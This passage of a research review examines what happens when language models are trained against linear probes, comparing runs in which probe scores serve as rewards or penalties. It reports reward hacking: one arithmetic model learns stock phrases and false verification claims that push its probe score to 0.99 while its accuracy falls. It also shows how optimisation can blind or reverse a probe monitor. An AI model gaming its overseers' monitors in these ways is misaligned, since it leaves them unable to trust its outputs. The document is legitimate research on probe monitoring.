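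Wehner and Fritz used a frozen probe to choose the preferred replies for preference training, which reduced toxic replies from 23% to 14%. Choosing them with a text classifier instead reduced toxic replies to 11%. Surprisingly, detection suffered more in the run that used no probe. After training with the classifier, AUROC was 0.87 for held-out probes and 0.77 for newly fitted ones, compared with 0.94 and 0.93 after training with the probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores rewards the model for keeping the features that the probe reads. That seems doubtful, because the policy received only pairs of texts in both cases. They describe their results as noisy, and the difference may disappear with more runs, but a probe can evidently get worse even when the model isn't trained against it.

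The sampled reward failed when the concept hardly varied in the scored texts, as the covariance formula predicts. Fel and colleagues used a sycophancy score to adjust the reward during preference training, but sycophancy fell no more than it would have with a lower learning rate. Less than 1% of the training pairs contained visible sycophancy.

### Difference-of-means and probe readers

Fel and colleagues also compared different directions using the same procedure, in which the reward was sampled from a frozen copy of the original model. Training with the difference of means lowered harmfulness to 0.01 in both models. The directions differed most in their results when the researchers began each answer with a compliant opening for the model to continue.

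| Reader on the frozen copy | Mistral, compliant opening | Llama, compliant opening |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Fitted probes of several kinds | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.44 |

This supports the second position and goes against the covariance argument, which favours the filter when the score is a sampled reward. But the researchers ran every reader only once, at the settings they had selected for the difference of means, so the probes might have done better at their own best settings. The researchers also did not match the readers for how far the policy had moved from the original model.

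Part of the gain may also come from a correlate, such as the wording of refusals. A direction that partly represents this wording would lower harmfulness and raise unnecessary refusals together. The models trained on the difference of means from a frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts, compared with 2% to 10% for the models trained through a probe. The filter may have done worse because of a mismatch in the noise, since the labelled answers came from a public dataset and the policy's own answers may vary in other ways.

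### A sampled reward that lowered accuracy

The clearest failure occurred in an experiment that passed no gradient through the probe's score. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. A program can check these answers exactly. They first trained the model on the program's verdicts, then fitted a probe to the hidden state at the end of its reasoning. The probe predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.98.

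They then used the probe's score as the only reward for 100 steps. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.32. A second run started from the earlier supervised model, which had not yet trained on the verdicts. In that run, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.99 and accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

The outputs of this second run contained many stock phrases. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of marker, such as "step by step" and claims to have verified the answer. The model trained on the program's verdicts averaged 2.0 kinds per output, and 15% of its outputs contained at least three. The model trained on the probe's score averaged 4.3, and all of its outputs contained at least three. The correlation between markers and correctness was 0.32 in the first model and 0.03 in the second. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted the probe on text from the first model but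 did not start this run from that model, so part of the difference may predate the probe reward.

Under the covariance formula, accuracy should rise at first, because correct answers got higher scores. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers did raise accuracy, from 0.55 to 0.67, but training on the score did not produce the expected rise. In the run that began from the verdict-trained model, accuracy had hardly moved after 20 steps (0.57 to 0.58), although the score had risen from 0.45 to 0.56.

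A likely reason is that real updates change many texts at once, which the formula does not account for. The right equation depends on the numbers in each puzzle, but the same phrases fit every puzzle, so an update that makes those phrases more likely raises the score on all of them. When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the program's verdict, so that wrong answers could get almost no reward, accuracy did not collapse.

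The model whose hidden states the probe scored also changed during training, because it was reloaded each round from the latest version of the policy. Some of the rise in the score could therefore have come from changes in the hidden states for the same text. No results were reported for a refitted probe, so the runs don't show whether the network still represented correctness.

They steered the model along the probe's direction before and after the first run. The table gives the model's accuracy under this steering minus its accuracy when steered along a random direction. A steering strength of 1 means adding a vector as long as the average hidden state.

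| Steering strength | Before training | After training | After training, another correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| 1 | +0.02 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Yeung and Ramaswamy take the +0.08 difference as a sign that optimisation gave the direction a causal role it had lacked. The evidence is weak. Steering along the probe raised accuracy only from 0.237 to 0.253, and most of the difference came from the random direction, which lowered accuracy to 0.170. Before training, the same comparison had already produced a difference of −0.07, with about 100 starting points.

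### What a falling probe score can reveal

The table below lists the runs. A dash means the researchers reported no comparable figure. Probe figures are AUROCs except in the file-opening rows, which give balanced accuracy.

| Run | How the score entered | Behaviour | Original probe afterwards | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libon and colleagues, frozen probe | gradient | harmfulness stayed above 0.40 | – | 0.88, 0.90 |
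| Libon and colleagues, updated probe | gradient | harmfulness fell, few refusals | – | 0.87, 0.90 |
| Fel and colleagues, fixed probe | gradient | harmfulness 0.70 to 0.53–0.62 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Fel and colleagues, refitted probe | gradient | harmfulness 0.70 to 0.05–0.07 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Fel and colleagues, difference of means | sampled, frozen reader | harmfulness 0.70 to 0.01 | 0.84–0.85 | – |
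| Fel and colleagues, file opening | sampled plus gradient | nearly eliminated | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Fel and colleagues, file opening | sampled | nearly eliminated | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Wehner and Fritz, fine-tuning | gradient | 35% toxic, against 38% without penalty | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Wehner and Fritz, preferences | sampled once, frozen reader | toxic replies 23% to 14% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | sampled, reader reloaded | accuracy 0.57 to 0.32 | – | – |

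Fel and colleagues compared two harmfulness runs with gradient. Behaviour barely improved in one and improved greatly in the other, but the original probe lost about the same amount of AUROC in both. A drop in the original probe's AUROC therefore doesn't show whether training changed the concept.

It can still narrow down the mechanism. If the readout is normally distributed with the same variance in both classes, the original probe's AUROC on a fixed set of texts is

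$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\; w\cdot m}{\sqrt{w^\top B w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $m$ and $B$ now describe the trained network. A uniform shift changes neither quantity. If a suppressor stops tracking the noise it used to cancel, the denominator grows and the AUROC falls towards 0.5. In the worked example with balanced data, a complete loss of that correlation would lower the AUROC from nearly 1 to 0.84, with the concept's direction unchanged.

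But losing a suppressor can't lower the AUROC below 0.5, because $w\cdot m$ stays positive. After 400 updates with gradient through the score, Fel and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.30 for the original probe on Mistral, while refitted probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. The difference between harmful and safe answers must have reversed along the original probe's weights. A nonlinear probe raised the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a control run without a harmfulness penalty, so the distinction was still mostly linear.

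The direction of the difference of means also changed when the original probe kept working. It turned by up to 62° in Mistral with gradient through the score, and by about 50° with the reward from a frozen copy. If the new part of the direction were at right angles to the probe's weights and nothing else changed, a turn of 50° would lower an AUROC of 0.87 to about 0.76, and a turn of 62° would lower it to about 0.70. The measured AUROC was higher than this estimate with the frozen copy, at 0.84, and lower with the gradient, at 0.64 or less. The gradient apparently turned the concept away from the old weights in particular, as one would expect from a loss that penalises movement along them.

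*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applies probes fitted on four base models, unchanged, to models that were derived from them without training against a probe. It cautions that a changed representation does not by itself mean a probe has failed.

### Which explanation fits which run

No run measured suppressors directly. A score gain along suppressors is compatible with Libon and colleagues' frozen-probe runs and with Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning, where behaviour changed little. After the fine-tuning, the original probe still ranked toxic and non-toxic examples well, and Wehner and Fritz believe that training mainly lowered all the scores. However, a uniform shift along the pattern would look the same if later layers absorbed it. These runs support the nuisance argument's prediction about behaviour but not its proposed mechanism.

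The probe score in the arithmetic runs probably rose because the models produced more text features that correlate with the concept. This explanation fits best because the stock phrases are visible in the text and the program's grading is exact. It may also account for the moralising answers and repeated refusals in Fel and colleagues' long runs. After 400 updates to Mistral, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85, but the model answered only 40% of safe prompts. After 1,000 updates to Llama, the figures were 0.86 and 58%.

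*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* provides independent evidence that probes depend on such text. It tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Removing the textual evidence of the behaviour lowered their AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Some of that evidence is a legitimate sign of the concept, but a policy may be able to change the wording without changing the behaviour.

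A change in the concept's direction best fits the runs in which Fel and colleagues passed a gradient through the probe's score. The original harmfulness probe failed, but a refitted linear probe still worked, and the difference of means had changed direction. In the file-opening run, the refitted weights had a cosine of 0.53 with the original ones, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the other policies. The concept's direction probably changed in this run too, although refitted weights also change direction when the noise changes.

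In some runs, the behaviour itself changed as intended. The models stopped opening the file, and Qwen3-14B contradicted its own beliefs less often. Optimising a probe's score therefore does not always leave the concept nearly unchanged. But when the only training signal is a gradient through a frozen probe, the score can improve a great deal while the behaviour improves little.

### A test that would decide

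A deciding experiment would first separate changes in the text from changes in the representation. Let $\bar h_0(y)$ be the original network's average hidden state on a set of texts $y$, and $\bar h_1(y)$ the trained network's. If $y_0$ are texts that the original model wrote and $y_1$ are texts that the trained model wrote, the total change is

$$\bar h_1(y_1)-\bar h_0(y_0) = \big[\bar h_0(y_1)-\bar h_0(y_0)\big] + \big[\bar h_1(y_1)-\bar h_0(y_1)\big].$$

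The left bracket contains only the effect of new text, and the right bracket only the effect of new weights. The LessWrong forum post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* uses the same idea. The researchers ran the trained policy's text through a frozen model, so any loss in a probe's performance had to come from the text.

Each bracket can then be split into $a\,d + k\,q + e$, where $d$ is the concept's direction, $q$ a correlate's direction and $e$ the remainder. Both directions should come from matched examples in which only the concept or only the correlate varies. Multiplying each part by $w$ gives its contribution to the readout.

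The split depends on how one measures distance, as the worked example shows. If the noise source $n$ rises by one unit, an ordinary least-squares fit gives a change of one full unit in the concept, because $n$ raises the concept's coordinate. A fit that weights each direction by the inverse noise covariance gives a change of only 0.04 units. If the suppressor alone falls by one unit, the ordinary fit correctly gives no change in the concept, but the weighted fit gives a change of 1.9 units. Neither fit is right in both cases, so the experiment needs a measure of the concept that doesn't use hidden states. Arithmetic puzzles and forbidden files are good test cases because a program can check the answer or log the event.

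For an unwanted concept, the explanations predict different combinations of results.

| What mainly changed | Original probe on old texts | Difference of means on old texts | Frozen copy's score on new texts | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressors | ranking intact or weaker, not reversed | same direction | little change | little change |
| Correlates in the text | little change | same direction | falls | little change |
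| The concept's direction | ranking weaker, possibly reversed | new direction | little change | little change |
| The amount of the concept | no fixed prediction | no fixed prediction | falls | falls |

The final part would compare rewards based on the filter and on the difference of means at equal KL divergence from the original policy. With a frozen reader and a small $\beta$, the divergence is about $\tfrac12\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$ and the concept shifts by $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,r)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

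$$\Delta c \approx \mathrm{corr}(c,r)\;\mathrm{sd}(c)\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

At a fixed divergence, the better reward is therefore the one whose score correlates more strongly with the concept in the policy's own outputs. Researchers can estimate this correlation before training by labelling a sample of outputs. In the worked example, if the policy varies the concept, the correlate and the noise independently, training the probe on data that contain the correlate gives a correlation of 0.59 for the filter and 0.58 for the difference of means. With balanced data, the correlations are 0.94 and 0.69, so the two rewards differ clearly only in that case.

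Repeating the comparison with a gradient through the score would test the first two positions against the third. If suppressors are the main problem, the difference of means should do much better than the filter when the gradient passes through the score, but not when the score is used as a sampled reward. If the concept's direction moves whenever a gradient reaches it, the difference of means and the filter should both fail with the gradient, even if the direction is right at the start.
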